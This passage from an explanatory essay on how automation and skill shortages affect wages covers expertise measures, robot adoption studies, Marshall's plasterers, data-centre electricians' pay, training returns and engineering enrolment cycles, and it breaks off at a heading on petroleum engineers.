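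Suppose machines can do every skilled task up to level 0.2. A fifth of the workforce has no skill above that level, and these people share the generic jobs at a single low wage. If machines then advance to 0.4, the skills of people between 0.2 and 0.4 no longer keep others out of their occupations, so their pay drops to the generic wage. The generic pool doubles to two-fifths of the workforce. Everyone above 0.4 earns more in this model, because machines do the simpler part of their work and no more people than before can do the rest.

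Autor and Thompson assume that buyers respond strongly to lower prices, so an occupation that becomes more productive can sell its extra output without a steep fall in price. They also assume that wages always adjust until everyone has a job. Under these conditions even the generic wage rises as machines advance, and the people who lose out are those who fall into the generic pool. General workers therefore do better in the model than in the plant example above, where 2,800 people lost their jobs.

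To test the model, Autor and Thompson used the words in official job descriptions to measure how much expertise each task takes. They reasoned that specialists coin precise terms for things outsiders rarely discuss, so they counted a word as expert if it is rare in general reading and appears in only a few subjects. One example is "conduit", from the description of an electrician's work. They averaged the scores of the words in each task, then of the tasks in each occupation, and adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. The scores can still be wrong. "Mop" is uncommon enough to look expert, and physicists' tasks can look simple because their descriptions use ordinary words.

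They then compared the US government's job descriptions of 1977 with those of 2018. They used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let them match tasks whose wording had changed. They counted tasks found only in 1977 as removed and tasks found only in 2018 as added. Two-thirds of the removed tasks were routine, compared with a sixth of the added ones.

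Across 303 occupations, those requiring more expertise paid more, even among workers with similar schooling. Between 1980 and 2018, an occupation whose expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between occupations) in a decade had pay growth about 1.8 per cent higher over that decade and employment growth about 5 per cent lower. A 10 per cent increase in an occupation's tasks went with 3.3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more jobs. Autor and Thompson conclude that extra tasks act like higher demand for an occupation, while extra expertise acts like a smaller supply of people who can do it.

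An occupation's pay might change for reasons that also change its tasks. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay rose in the 173 occupations predicted to become more expert, relative to the others in their broad group, and fell in the 127 predicted to become less so. The employment results are weaker, and show no clear pattern until Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations whose numbers collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe and milling machine operators. The machine operators matter for a factory because their case shows that automation can empty a skilled occupation without leaving a smaller, better-paid core.

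The measure is also least informative about the plant's technicians. In the broad group that includes technicians, firefighters and police, the link between expertise and pay is weak and not statistically significant. Machine-tool programmers score well below electricians, although their average pay differs by only about eight per cent. After allowing for other factors, changes in expertise explain about four per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations, so they can account for only a small part of what any one group earns.

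### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson illustrate the argument with two office jobs that computers partly automated. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Software took over much of this, and the clerks kept the problems that needed judgement. Stock and inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their work, such as calculating prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting, weighing and shelving.

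| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while almost a third of their jobs disappeared, whereas inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent as their number nearly tripled. Inventory clerks had started with higher pay, so neither starting pay nor the amount of routine work would have predicted the result. In the 2026 slides, Autor and Thompson compare an even closer pair, accounting clerks and payroll clerks, at the 28th and 33rd percentiles of pay in 1980. Removing routine tasks would raise the measured expertise of accounting clerks by about two standard deviations and lower that of payroll clerks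 by as much.

For the plant, this means that machines can turn one skilled job into a general one while making another scarcer. If software made fault-finding so simple that a loader could follow its instructions, the surplus of loaders would reach the technicians. If it took over only the readings, the same surplus would stay outside. (AI systems that take over expert tasks belong to the first case.)

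Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for the accounting clerks' lost jobs. Software may have made each clerk so productive that businesses needed fewer of them to do a limited amount of bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson's model excludes this by assuming that demand is elastic. If demand was in fact saturated, employers may have kept the most capable clerks and let the others go, which would have raised average pay without any shortage. The two explanations differ on whether employers would have hired more qualified clerks in 2018 if more had been available. Data on vacancies and how long they took to fill would help to settle this, but the study does not include them.

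The pay figures are also hard to interpret, because pay in an occupation can change when employers pay the same people differently or when different people do the work. Autor and Thompson found signs of both but could not separate them reliably. Average pay in bookkeeping excludes people who left the occupation, who may have earned less afterwards.

Employers can also change which tasks make up a job, which the model does not allow. Gans gives the example of a hospital that starts to use AI to read scans. It could widen the radiologists' role to include checking the software, or hire a specialist to do that. Similarly, when general workers are cheap and plentiful, the plant's manager could give readings and lubrication to a general worker on $40,000, which would free the technicians to work on faults, as software would. In the O-ring arithmetic, a helper who does the simple task at a quality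 of 0.6 raises the technician's output by a fifth. A surplus of general workers could therefore make each technician more valuable even if no machine took over any part of the job, provided that the helpers do only the simple tasks and do not learn the rest.

### Pay in firms that bought robots

Anders Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* links Danish records of workers and firms to information on industrial robot purchases. Humlum compared firms that adopted robots with similar firms that had not, before and after the robots arrived. Adopters produced more, cut back on production workers and hired more of what Humlum calls tech workers, a group that includes technicians and engineers.

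Humlum then used a model of how people choose and change occupations to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Robots raised average real wages by about 0.8 per cent but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by about 5 per cent. The pay advantage of tech jobs grew as robots spread. Older production workers bore most of the losses, since younger ones still had time to move into tech work. Robots accounted for about a quarter of the fall in production workers' share of employment since 1990, but only about 8 per cent of the rise in tech workers' share, so most of the growth in demand for technical workers in Denmark had other causes. The wage figures depend on the model's assumptions about how easily people change occupations, because nobody can observe what Danish wages would have been without robots.

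In *Robots and Workers* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, Hans Koster and Ceren Ozgen followed Dutch firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots increased their output and total hours of work, while their competitors in the same industry shrank. Blue-collar workers whose tasks robots could do earned less and were less likely to be in work, while other employees gained. Robots at competing firms also hurt these blue-collar workers. Anyone counting jobs only at the adopting firms would have concluded that robots created employment, and would have missed the surplus of workers building up at rival firms.

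Erling Barth and colleagues followed workers and firms in Norwegian manufacturing over time in *How Robots Change Within-Firm Wage Inequality* (2020). After firms introduced robots, pay rose for highly skilled employees relative to low-skilled ones, and managers gained more than workers in other occupations. A shortage of people who can repair robots does not easily explain the managers' gain. Some of the increase may instead be a share of the firm's higher profits, which would go to employees with influence over pay as well as to those with scarce skills.

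In all three studies, robots widened the gap between skilled and less skilled workers, but none of the studies measures how a surplus of general workers affects technicians' pay. Because a robot displaces production workers and creates work for technicians at the same time, comparing firms with and without robots shows only the combined effect. Technicians might have gained even more if the displaced workers had found other jobs quickly, or less if those workers' cheap labour had not held down the cost of the firms' remaining tasks. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare places where similar firms installed similar robots but the number of available general workers differed.

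Firms also choose when to buy robots, and a growing firm may both automate and raise skilled pay because it is growing. Comparing similar firms reduces this problem but does not remove it. "Tech workers" in Denmark and "other workers" in the Netherlands are also broad categories that include many people who never work with robots, so the average could hide a large gain for controls engineers and none for office staff. Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway all have extensive collective bargaining, which may have kept general pay higher and pay gaps smaller than they would have been elsewhere.

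## Why scarce skills gain so much in the short run

In the packing-line example, the district's 50 plants automated at the same time and ended up about 240 technicians short. Nobody can train that many in a month, so until new ones arrive, the plants can only compete for people who already have the skill. This competition can raise pay by a larger percentage than demand has risen.

### The short-run formula

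Suppose that employers want 20 per cent more technicians than before at the present rate of pay. The earlier rule for newcomers then works in reverse, and pay rises until employers give up some of the posts and extra technicians fill the others:

rise in pay (%) = rise in demand at the old pay (%) ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand)

With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.1, pay rises by 20 ÷ 0.6, or 33 per cent. If the supply elasticity is 2 instead, pay rises by 20 ÷ 2.5, or 8 per cent. The table applies the formula to the district's 1,000 technicians, who each earn $100,000.

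| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Technicians' pay | Extra technicians | Posts employers give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $140,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 33% | $133,000 | 33 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 20% | $120,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8% | $108,000 | 160 | 40 |

A supply elasticity of 0.1 is a guess at what a district can manage within a few months. The 33 extra technicians might be retired people who come back, supervisors who return to the tools, or electricians who move from the next county. A value of 2 fits a period long enough for training. (The formula is an approximation that drifts when changes are large. With constant elasticities the exact rises are 36 and 7.6 per cent.)

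At a supply elasticity of 0.1, the district's employers spend about $38 million a year more on technical pay, and $33 million of it goes to the 1,000 people who were already technicians. They were willing to work for $100,000, so the increase is almost entirely a rent. During a glut of general workers, the same jump in demand would hardly raise loaders' pay. Plenty of people already want loading jobs at the going wage, so employers could hire 20 per cent more loaders without offering much more.

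The elasticity of demand matters as much as the elasticity of supply. With a supply elasticity of 0.1, technicians' pay rises by 67 per cent if the demand elasticity is 0.2, by half that if it is 0.5, and by 12.5 per cent if it is 1.5.

### Marshall's plasterers

The English economist Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) gives the classic account of why employers sometimes accept very high pay. Marshall imagined a strike by plasterers in a building trade that was otherwise in balance. With fewer plasterers working, fewer houses are finished, and buyers will pay somewhat more for each. Bricks, timber and the other trades cost no more than before. The most that builders can offer plasterers is the price of a house minus the cost of everything else in it.

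Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage of this kind can raise pay a lot. Builders must have no good substitute for the skill at a moderate price. Buyers must be reluctant to go without the product. Pay for the skill must be only a small part of the product's total cost. And a small drop in output must cause a large drop in the price of the product's other inputs.

The plant example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose the plant covers its $20 million of yearly costs by selling 100 lots at $200,000 each, with $80,000 from each lot going to general workers and $20,000 to technicians. Then a tenth of the industry's technicians leave and nothing can replace them, so output falls to 90 lots at this plant and by the same proportion at its rivals. If buyers will pay five per cent more for the smaller quantity, each lot sells for $210,000. The other costs per lot have not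 changed, so $30,000 is left for technicians, and the pay of those who remain can rise by half, from $100,000 to $150,000.

The calculation so far has assumed that the 20 general workers the plant no longer needs find work elsewhere at $40,000, so general pay has not fallen. Marshall's fourth condition covers the case where they cannot find such work. If bricklayers "cannot easily find other things to do" and cannot afford to be idle, he wrote, they may accept much lower earnings, which leaves more to pay the plasterers. Suppose that general pay at the plant falls to $38,000. Each lot then costs $4,000 less in general labour, so the amount left for technicians rises to $34,000 and their pay can reach $170,000. As in the two-group example, each technician can gain ten dollars for every dollar that a general worker loses.

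A glut can have this effect even if no technician leaves. Suppose that closures elsewhere bring so many applicants that general pay falls to $36,000. The plants cannot make more lots without more technicians, so the price stays at $200,000 and each lot costs $8,000 less to make. If the plants compete for technicians, that saving goes into technical pay, which rises by 40 per cent to $140,000. The two-group formula gives this result when the elasticity of substitution is close to zero. The example is also close to a special case that Marshall took from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in which every input but one has unlimited substitutes at a fixed price. The remaining input then receives whatever is left of the product's price after the others are paid. The example comes close to this case because a glut makes general workers extremely easy to replace.

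Technicians gain only if employers bid for them. Otherwise the owners keep the saving or it goes to buyers. Marshall did not think the process was automatic. He wrote that a shock usually reduces employers' earnings first, and that employers then pass on much of the loss by discharging some workers and cutting the wages of others, in ways that depend on unions and bargaining.

Buyers hardly notice a pay rise for scarce skills when those skills are a small share of total cost. Marshall observed that a 50 per cent rise in plasterers' wages would add very little to the price of a house. At the plant, the same rise for technicians adds five per cent to total costs, but for general workers it would add 20 per cent, which buyers would notice.

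Marshall also described what limits these gains, which he called the principle of substitution. Plasterers' wages would stop rising if builders could do without plaster, or if people outside the trade could do the work tolerably well. Builders could also change the design of the house, since few buyers are sure how much plasterwork they want. The plant can likewise buy machines with sealed units that a loader can swap, pay the manufacturer to diagnose faults remotely, or run a simpler line. These changes take time, so the technicians have the most bargaining power in the first months.

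### Shortages that last while pay rises

Both the formula and Marshall's argument assume that pay moves straight to the level that matches supply with demand. In practice, employers can report empty posts for years while pay climbs slowly. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron explained how in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), which dealt with complaints that American industry could not find enough engineers and scientists. They assumed that pay rises faster the larger the shortage is:

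yearly rise in pay (%) = reaction speed × shortage (% of the workforce)

If demand rises once and then holds steady, pay rises until the shortage closes. If demand keeps growing, the pay needed to fill every post keeps rising too, actual pay lags behind it, and the shortage lasts as long as the growth does. Arrow and Capron called this a dynamic shortage. Its size is the yearly rise in the pay needed to fill every post, divided by the speed at which pay reacts to a shortage.

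Suppose that demand for technicians in the district grows six per cent a year faster than their number. If the elasticities of supply and demand add up to 0.6, pay would have to rise by ten per cent a year to keep up. If employers raise pay by two per cent a year for each one per cent of posts they cannot fill, the shortage settles at five per cent, or about 50 empty posts. Pay then rises by ten per cent a year but stays about eight per cent below the level that would fill them. If demand then stopped growing, pay would keep rising for a while, and the shortage would halve about every seven months.

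Arrow and Capron thought employers were slow to raise pay because managers need time to realise that the usual offer no longer attracts anyone, and more time to get a higher one approved. Engineers on long contracts also do not hear at once what other employers would pay them. A firm may also have to raise its existing staff's pay to match a newcomer's. If a plant hires a 21st technician at $110,000 and raises the other 20 from $100,000 to the same level, the hire costs $310,000 in the first year, and the manager may prefer to leave the post empty.

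In a dynamic shortage, pay for the scarce skill should rise faster than other pay. If jobs stay unfilled for years while relative pay is flat, employers may be unwilling to offer what the workers could get elsewhere. Forecasts of how many workers an industry "needs" often leave out pay. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) describes a model from Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, which puts the need for extra US construction workers at 349,000 in 2026. The model assumes about 3,450 jobs for each additional $1 billion of construction spending.

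### Electricians on data-centre projects

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and other online services, are a clear current example of a jump in demand for a scarce skill. The scarce workers are electricians, who build these automated sites but do not run them. A typical project employs about 1,600 to 1,700 people during construction, according to IRMI's *Elevated Construction and Power Generation Equipment Costs for AI Data Centers*, and most of them move on when it opens. The electricians' pay is therefore good evidence of how a sudden shortage affects wages, but not of what a plant's permanent technicians earn.

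Osmonbekov reports KPMG's analysis of federal data on the 12 states with the most data-centre construction, where weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose by nearly 7 per cent a year between early 2024 and early 2026. Pay across all industries nationwide rose by about 4 per cent a year. In the first quarter of 2026, pay nationwide at electrical contractors working on non-residential buildings was 6.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, compared with 2.6 per cent at those working on homes, the widest gap since at least 2000.

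Two years of pay growth at 7 per cent instead of 4 raises relative pay by about six per cent. That is well short of 33 per cent, partly because a data-centre developer can hire electricians from other builders instead of waiting for new ones to train. The supply of electricians to one kind of project is therefore much more elastic than the national supply, at least until other builders raise their own pay. Weekly pay also depends on hours, so some of the rise may come from overtime and not a higher hourly rate.

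The job figures are consistent with workers moving from homebuilding to other construction. Contractors who work on homes cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while those who work on data centres, factories and offices added 80,600. Even if every lost homebuilding job had supplied a worker to the other group, that would account for only about a third of its growth. These totals also include trades other than electricians.

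In a September 2026 survey by the national homebuilders' association, an average of 47 per cent of builders reported shortages across nine trades, up from 42 per cent in April 2025 and above any figure from the boom of 2004 to 2006. Shortages have grown even though builders started only about 1.36 million homes last year, compared with more than 1.8 million a year in the boom, which suggests that they have not matched what other employers pay. Ken Simonson, chief economist at the Associated General Contractors of America, doubts that data centres are the main cause of the slump in homebuilding, which he attributes mostly to high mortgage rates and house prices.

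KPMG's *Slight blip up in construction* (2026) put total construction spending 0.4 per cent lower in December 2025 than a year before, while construction labour costs rose by 4.3 per cent. Demand had shifted towards particular projects and skills. Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots* compared payrolls at more than 400,000 small and medium-sized businesses and found that trades workers were benefiting in counties with many data-centre projects. But areas with many projects do not always pay well. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage growth in construction jobs?* found that experienced carpenters, plumbers and cooling mechanics in Texas earned $5,000 to $8,000 less than the national average. It suggested that the state's lower living costs and strong supply of labour explain this, and that cheaper labour may help attract developers.

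Developers tolerate high pay mainly because delay costs them more. Simonson says they will pay for overtime, and for travel, meals and housing to bring in workers from other states, because these costs are minor next to the income from opening early. Paying 500 electricians an extra $1,000 a week for 40 weeks would cost a developer $20 million, about what a site earning $1 billion a year takes in one week. Demand has also held up as costs have risen. A survey by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, cited by Voltgrid News, found that building a data centre cost 13 per cent more in 2026 than a year earlier.

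It is less certain that electricians' wages are a small share of a data centre's cost. Tom's Hardware's *Exploding AI data center build outs delay Texas housing projects* cites an electricians' union estimate that electrical work takes 45 to 70 per cent of the construction budget. If all of that were wages, Marshall's condition that the labour be a small share of total cost would plainly fail. But electrical budgets normally include transformers, switchgear and cable, which can cost more than the labour to install them, and the construction budget leaves out most of the cost of the computers. The income lost through delay probably explains developers' behaviour better than a small wage bill does.

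### Testing the $280,000 salary

Some reports put data-centre pay far above the KPMG figures. Saleem (2026), in *Data Center Electricians Are Now Earning $280,000 Per Year*, supports the headline with a social-media post from the betting site Polymarket, which said young electricians were "reportedly" earning up to that amount. IRMI, an insurance research publisher, says some skilled workers receive over $200,000 in total, including signing bonuses.

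Official figures are much lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* profile puts median pay at $63,190 a year in May 2025, and a tenth of electricians earned more than $108,510. Even in Oregon, the best-paid state, the average was $99,750, according to EC&M's *The Top 5 Highest Paying Cities for Electricians 2025*.

The two sets of numbers measure different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that the official survey records pay for normal hours. It leaves out overtime, shift premiums, signing bonuses and the self-employed, and it combines three years of responses, so it is slow to reflect a boom. To make the comparison fair, the table adds overtime back, assuming 50 working weeks a year and time and a half after 40 hours.

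| Hourly rate | 40-hour weeks | 60-hour weeks | 72-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30.38 (national median) | $61,000 | $106,000 | $134,000 |
| $47.96 (Oregon average) | $96,000 | $168,000 | $211,000 |
| $52.17 (start of the top tenth) | $104,000 | $183,000 | $230,000 |

An electrician at the 90th percentile of pay who worked six 12-hour days a week all year would still fall $50,000 short of $280,000. Earning that much would take about $64 an hour on that schedule, or $80 an hour with 60-hour weeks. A few people with rare certificates, double time on Sundays and a large bonus may do so, so the claim could be true as a maximum, but it is wrong as a description of what data-centre electricians earn. The best-paid tenth could earn $200,000 if they worked very long hours. The Beacon reports that overtime on six-day weeks can lift pay at Kansas City's data-centre sites well above $100,000, which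 matches the table's result for an ordinary electrician.

Long hours may also explain a conflict between two accounts from Abilene, Texas, both from the electrical contractor Scotty Wristen. Tom's Hardware reports that Wristen pays $20 an hour and that data centres offer up to $35, or 75 per cent more, plus overtime. Voltgrid News, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports that they pay at least three times what Wristen can, and that one local company lost 42 workers in a day. Forty hours at $20 comes to $800 a week, while 60 hours at $35 with overtime comes to $2,450, about three times as much. Both accounts could therefore be accurate, but much of the difference in weekly pay would come from 20 more hours of work rather than from scarcity. Voltgrid News notes that the comparison relies on one electrician's word.

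### Technicians who maintain automated plants

Pay for the people who keep factories running has been much steadier. The plant's technicians are closest to industrial machinery mechanics, who find and repair faults in equipment such as conveyors and robotic welding arms. In May 2025 the Bureau counted 439,640 of these mechanics, with average pay of $68,460 and a median of $31.02 an hour. Janitors and cleaners averaged $38,760, close to the pay of the plant's general workers, so the skill premium was about 1.8, compared with 2.5 at the plant. The plant's $100,000 is more than most mechanics earn, as O*NET OnLine's *National Wages* puts the top tenth at $92,730 or more in 2024. Electrical and electronics engineers, whose work is closer to a controls engineer's, had median pay of $125,040 in 2025.

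Between May 2024 and May 2025, national median pay rose by 1.2 per cent for mechanics and 1.3 per cent for electricians, compared with 3 per cent for all workers. The figures average three years of data, so comparing neighbouring years is rough, and they exclude overtime. But they give no sign that automation was raising the typical maintenance technician's hourly pay faster than everyone else's.

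One likely reason is that demand for maintenance grows steadily. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights* profile projects 13 per cent more jobs between 2024 and 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations, and attributes the growth to the spread of automated machinery. If demand grew at that pace, about 1.2 per cent a year, and the two elasticities added up to 0.6, pay would need to rise by only about two per cent a year relative to other jobs, even with no new training. A mechanic can also learn the work in a year or more, much less time than an electrician's apprenticeship takes, so supply has time to respond.

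Within the group, the Bureau expects 16 per cent more industrial machinery mechanics but 3 per cent fewer machinery maintenance workers, who do the simpler cleaning, lubrication and testing. Mechanics are taking over some of those tasks, and software that predicts faults lets plants schedule the rest more efficiently.

The number of mechanics may not be growing. Earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, apparently from May 2023, put it at 412,650, so the survey of employers shows growth of about 6.5 per cent in two years. But FRED's *Employed full time* series, which draws on a survey of households, shows full-time mechanics in a slightly broader category falling from 426,000 in 2021 to 302,000 in 2025. The employer survey is far larger and probably more reliable for a single occupation. Still, a fall of more than a quarter is hard to dismiss as noise, and if it is real, it would be enough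 to explain slow growth in pay.

Mechanics' average pay also differs widely between industries. In the earlier figures, mechanics in electricity generation and supply averaged $95,200 and those in petroleum and coal products $93,910, while those in knitting mills averaged $40,590. Better-paid industries may employ mechanics with more experience, or have stronger unions. But the pattern also fits Marshall's reasoning, because an hour's stoppage costs far more at a refinery than at a knitting mill, so the refinery can pay a mechanic more.

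## How training erodes high pay in the long run

High pay during a shortage gives other people a reason to learn the skill. As newly trained people enter the field, pay falls again. How far it falls depends on what training costs and who can take it up.

### The pay that just repays training

In the benchmark case, which economists call free entry, anyone may train, and people keep training until a technician's career is worth no more than a general worker's. The simplest version quantifies Adam Smith's point that an artisan must recover the cost of training with interest. It assumes that training takes T years, during which the trainee earns nothing and pays no fees, that everyone can borrow at the same interest rate, r, and that careers are so long that their end hardly matters.

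Money that arrives later is worth less now. At 8 per cent interest, a dollar due in four years is worth exp(−0.08 × 4), or about 73 cents, where exp is the exponential function that describes continuous compounding. A general worker's pay of G a year is worth G/r today, so $40,000 a year is worth $500,000. A technician's pay of W a year, starting T years from now, is worth (W/r) × exp(−rT). The two careers are worth the same when:

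technicians' pay = general workers' pay × exp(rT)

With four years of training and 8 per cent interest, the multiplier is about 1.38, so pay of $55,000 would be enough to draw people away from general work at $40,000. The plant pays technicians $100,000, so by this measure about $45,000 of their yearly pay is rent. At that pay, a technician's career is worth about $908,000 to someone about to start training, and training would be worthwhile even for someone who had to borrow at 22 per cent.

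The result is sensitive to both assumptions, as the table shows for general pay of $40,000.

| Years of training | 4% interest | 8% interest | 15% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $41,600 | $43,300 | $46,500 |
| 2 | $43,300 | $46,900 | $54,000 |
| 4 | $46,900 | $55,100 | $72,900 |
| 6 | $50,800 | $64,600 | $98,400 |

If the job took six years to learn and trainees could borrow only at 15 per cent, nearly all of the $100,000 would be a normal return on training. Fees of $10,000 a year for four years raise the required pay a little, from $55,000 to about $59,000. An apprentice who earned half of general pay while learning would need only about $47,500 afterwards. Age matters more, since someone with ten working years left, four of them spent in training, would need almost $80,000.

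The formula also leaves out differences between people. Some would dislike the work or fail the course, so employers may have to pay more than $55,000 to attract the last few people they need. If so, pay settles at the higher level, and those who would have trained for less earn a permanent rent.

A small number of trainees would be enough to bring pay down. If the elasticity of demand for technicians is again 0.5, adding about 350 technicians to the district's 1,000 would lower their pay from $100,000 to $55,000. Those 350 trainees would be 3.5 per cent of the district's general workers.

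Actual pay does not closely match the simple formula. Starting from US janitors' average pay, even two unpaid years of training at 8 per cent would justify only about $45,500 for an industrial machinery mechanic, $23,000 less than the average mechanic earned in 2025. Some of that gap may reward experience, aptitude or unpleasant conditions, so it may not all be rent.

### How a glut makes training cheaper

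Most of the cost of training is the pay that a trainee gives up. Over four years at $40,000, that comes to $160,000. If a lasting glut of general workers cuts their pay to $36,000, the forgone pay falls to $144,000 and more people train. Under free entry, people keep training until technicians earn 1.38 times $36,000, or about $50,000. Technicians' long-run pay falls by the same ten per cent as general pay, so the skill premium is the same as it would have been without the glut.

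Unemployment has the same effect when general pay cannot fall. Suppose a minimum wage keeps general pay at $40,000, but general workers expect to be unemployed, without benefits, a fifth of the time. They then expect to earn $32,000 a year, so a technician's wage of $44,000 is enough to make training worthwhile.

The earlier result, that ten per cent more general workers could raise technicians' pay by about five per cent, was calculated with the number of technicians held fixed. With free entry, stronger demand for technicians brings in more of them until pay returns to the level that covers the cost of training. Whether general workers complement or substitute for technicians then affects how many technicians the district employs but has little effect on what they earn.

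Some evidence suggests that people respond to the pay they would give up. *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, a master's thesis by Syverson (1988), describes a study of American lawyers by the economist Peter Pashigian, who found that higher earnings outside the law went with fewer lawyers and fewer new admissions to the bar. *Investment over the Business Cycle* (Blom, Cadena and Keys, 2020) found that bachelor's graduates who had faced high unemployment during their school years chose better-paid and more difficult subjects. All of these people were going to college anyway, though, and a laid-off loader of 45 may respond differently to the same incentives.

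If technicians earn $100,000 despite a surplus of general workers, either trainees have not yet had time to qualify or something keeps them out, such as the cost of living while they learn. If that pay lasted through decades of surplus, there would have to be a barrier to entry.

### The cobweb

If students choose a career by what it pays today, too many of them may train at once. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the resulting cycle, using the founding of NASA, the US space agency, in 1958 as an example of a sudden rise in demand. Pay jumps because training engineers takes time, and employers complain of a shortage for about four years. Meanwhile, the high pay attracts students. They graduate together, pay drops, and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, which leads to the next shortage.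 The cycle is called a cobweb because its path on a supply-and-demand diagram winds inwards like a spider's web.

A small example shows the mechanism. Let S be the number of technicians in a large region, in thousands, and let pay be in thousands of dollars a year. Employers' demand sets pay, and pay sets the number of technicians one training period later:

pay = 200 − 5 × S

next period's S = 0.15 × pay

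| Period | Technicians | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | 22,500 | $87,500 |
| 3 | 13,100 | $134,000 |
| 4 | 20,200 | $99,000 |
| 5 | 14,900 | $126,000 |

The market settles at about 17,100 technicians earning $114,000. Until then, each swing in pay is three-quarters as large as the one before, because 5 × 0.15 is 0.75. If the second rule used 0.25 instead of 0.15, each swing would be a quarter larger than the last and the market would never settle.

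Students who train because technicians earn $150,000 in the first period start work at $87,500, while those put off by the $87,500 miss the $134,000 that follows. Both groups would do better to predict how many other students will train. If all students did so, 17,100 would train at once and pay would go straight from $150,000 to $114,000, with no glut of technicians in between. If students instead expected a wage halfway between today's and the long-run one, pay in the second period would fall to about $101,000 and the swings would die out quickly.

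### Do engineers follow a cobweb?

Richard Freeman, a Harvard economist, tested the idea on American engineers in the 1970s. In Freeman's model, the number of first-year engineering students rises with engineers' starting pay and falls with pay in other professions. Starting pay falls when a large class graduates, and rises with spending on research and development and with output of durable goods. A large graduating class therefore leads fewer students to start engineering.

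The enrolment swings that the model is meant to explain were large. By Syverson's figures, the number of first-year engineering students rose from 30,100 in 1950 to 78,800 in 1957. It was down to 51,900 in 1973, up to 115,300 in 1982, and back down to 99,200 in 1986. Population does not explain these swings, since the number of 18-year-old men was rising while enrolment fell sharply in the early 1970s.

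Syverson re-estimated Freeman's equations with newer data. The version published in 1976 held up well, but an earlier version did not, perhaps because the figures for the 1940s and early 1950s were poor. Estimated on data up to 1984, the model predicted enrolment of 103,059 in 1985, when the actual figure was 103,225, and its prediction for 1986 was about 3,200 too low. These forecasts are weaker support for the model than they seem, because the equation includes enrolment in the two previous years, which predicts the next year's enrolment well whatever students' reasons for enrolling.

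Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, reviewed this and similar work on physicists, economists, lawyers and teachers. The elasticity of supply of newcomers to a profession was typically below 1 in the short run and between 3 and 4 in the long run, though the abstract gives 2 to 3. Freeman added that total supply is much less elastic, because few established specialists go back to school to change field. The estimates also implied that the engineers' cobweb was stable, so only a large shock would cause serious overshooting.

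This gives an idea of how long the plant's district might wait for its 350 extra technicians. Suppose that 25 people a year would train if technicians earned $55,000, enough to replace those who retire. At $100,000, an elasticity of 1 would raise that number to about 45 a year, and the gap would take about 17 years to close. An elasticity of 3 would raise it to about 150 a year, and the gap would close in less than three years. Training adds four years in either case. Both estimates are too short, since fewer people will enrol as pay falls. The textbook cobweb model leaves out this slow build-up because it replaces the whole workforce in every period.

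In Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen's model, people decide whether to study engineering based on the earnings they expect over a career, and those expectations depend on how many engineers will already be working when they graduate. Full engineering schools therefore deter the next year's applicants before pay changes. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* reports that Ryoo and Rosen tried several kinds of expectation, including the cobweb model's, in which students consider only current wages. They concluded that students look ahead, so supply should be less volatile than the cobweb model implies. Ryoo and Rosen (2004) called enrolment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects in *The Engineering Labor Market*. They agree with Freeman that engineering students respond strongly to pay, but disagree with him about whether students can foresee a glut.

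Swings in enrolment don't by themselves show whether students look ahead. Government research budgets grew in the 1950s and shrank around 1970, and far-sighted students would also have moved in and out of engineering as funding rose and fell. Participants in a workshop summarised by the National Academies doubted that anyone could predict the turning points, which students most need to know.

Employers do not forecast pay very well either. *Wage Expectations in the Labor Market* (Leonard, 1980) used an annual survey in which about 170 companies predicted what they would pay new graduates six months later. They were wrong by only about two per cent on average, but they usually guessed too low. Their errors for engineers were also related to how many students had enrolled three or four years earlier, a mistake they could have avoided because the enrolment figures were public. If large companies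 overlook students who are already enrolled, a typical 18-year-old probably does too.

Employers can shorten the cycle if they do not have to wait for students to graduate. The National Academy of Engineering points out that skilled immigrants on temporary visas can arrive within about a year. Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) studied the internet boom of the 1990s in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*. The number of computer scientists and software developers working in the United States rose by 161 per cent in ten years, but their real weekly pay rose by only 18 per cent. Computer science grew from about 2 per cent of bachelor's degrees in 1995 to more than 4 per cent in 2002, and employers also hired foreigners and people from other technical jobs. In the paper's model, if firms had been unable to hire more foreigners than in 1994, computer scientists' pay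 in 2004 would have been about 3 to 4 per cent higher and enrolment 20 to 25 per cent higher.

### Petroleum engineers

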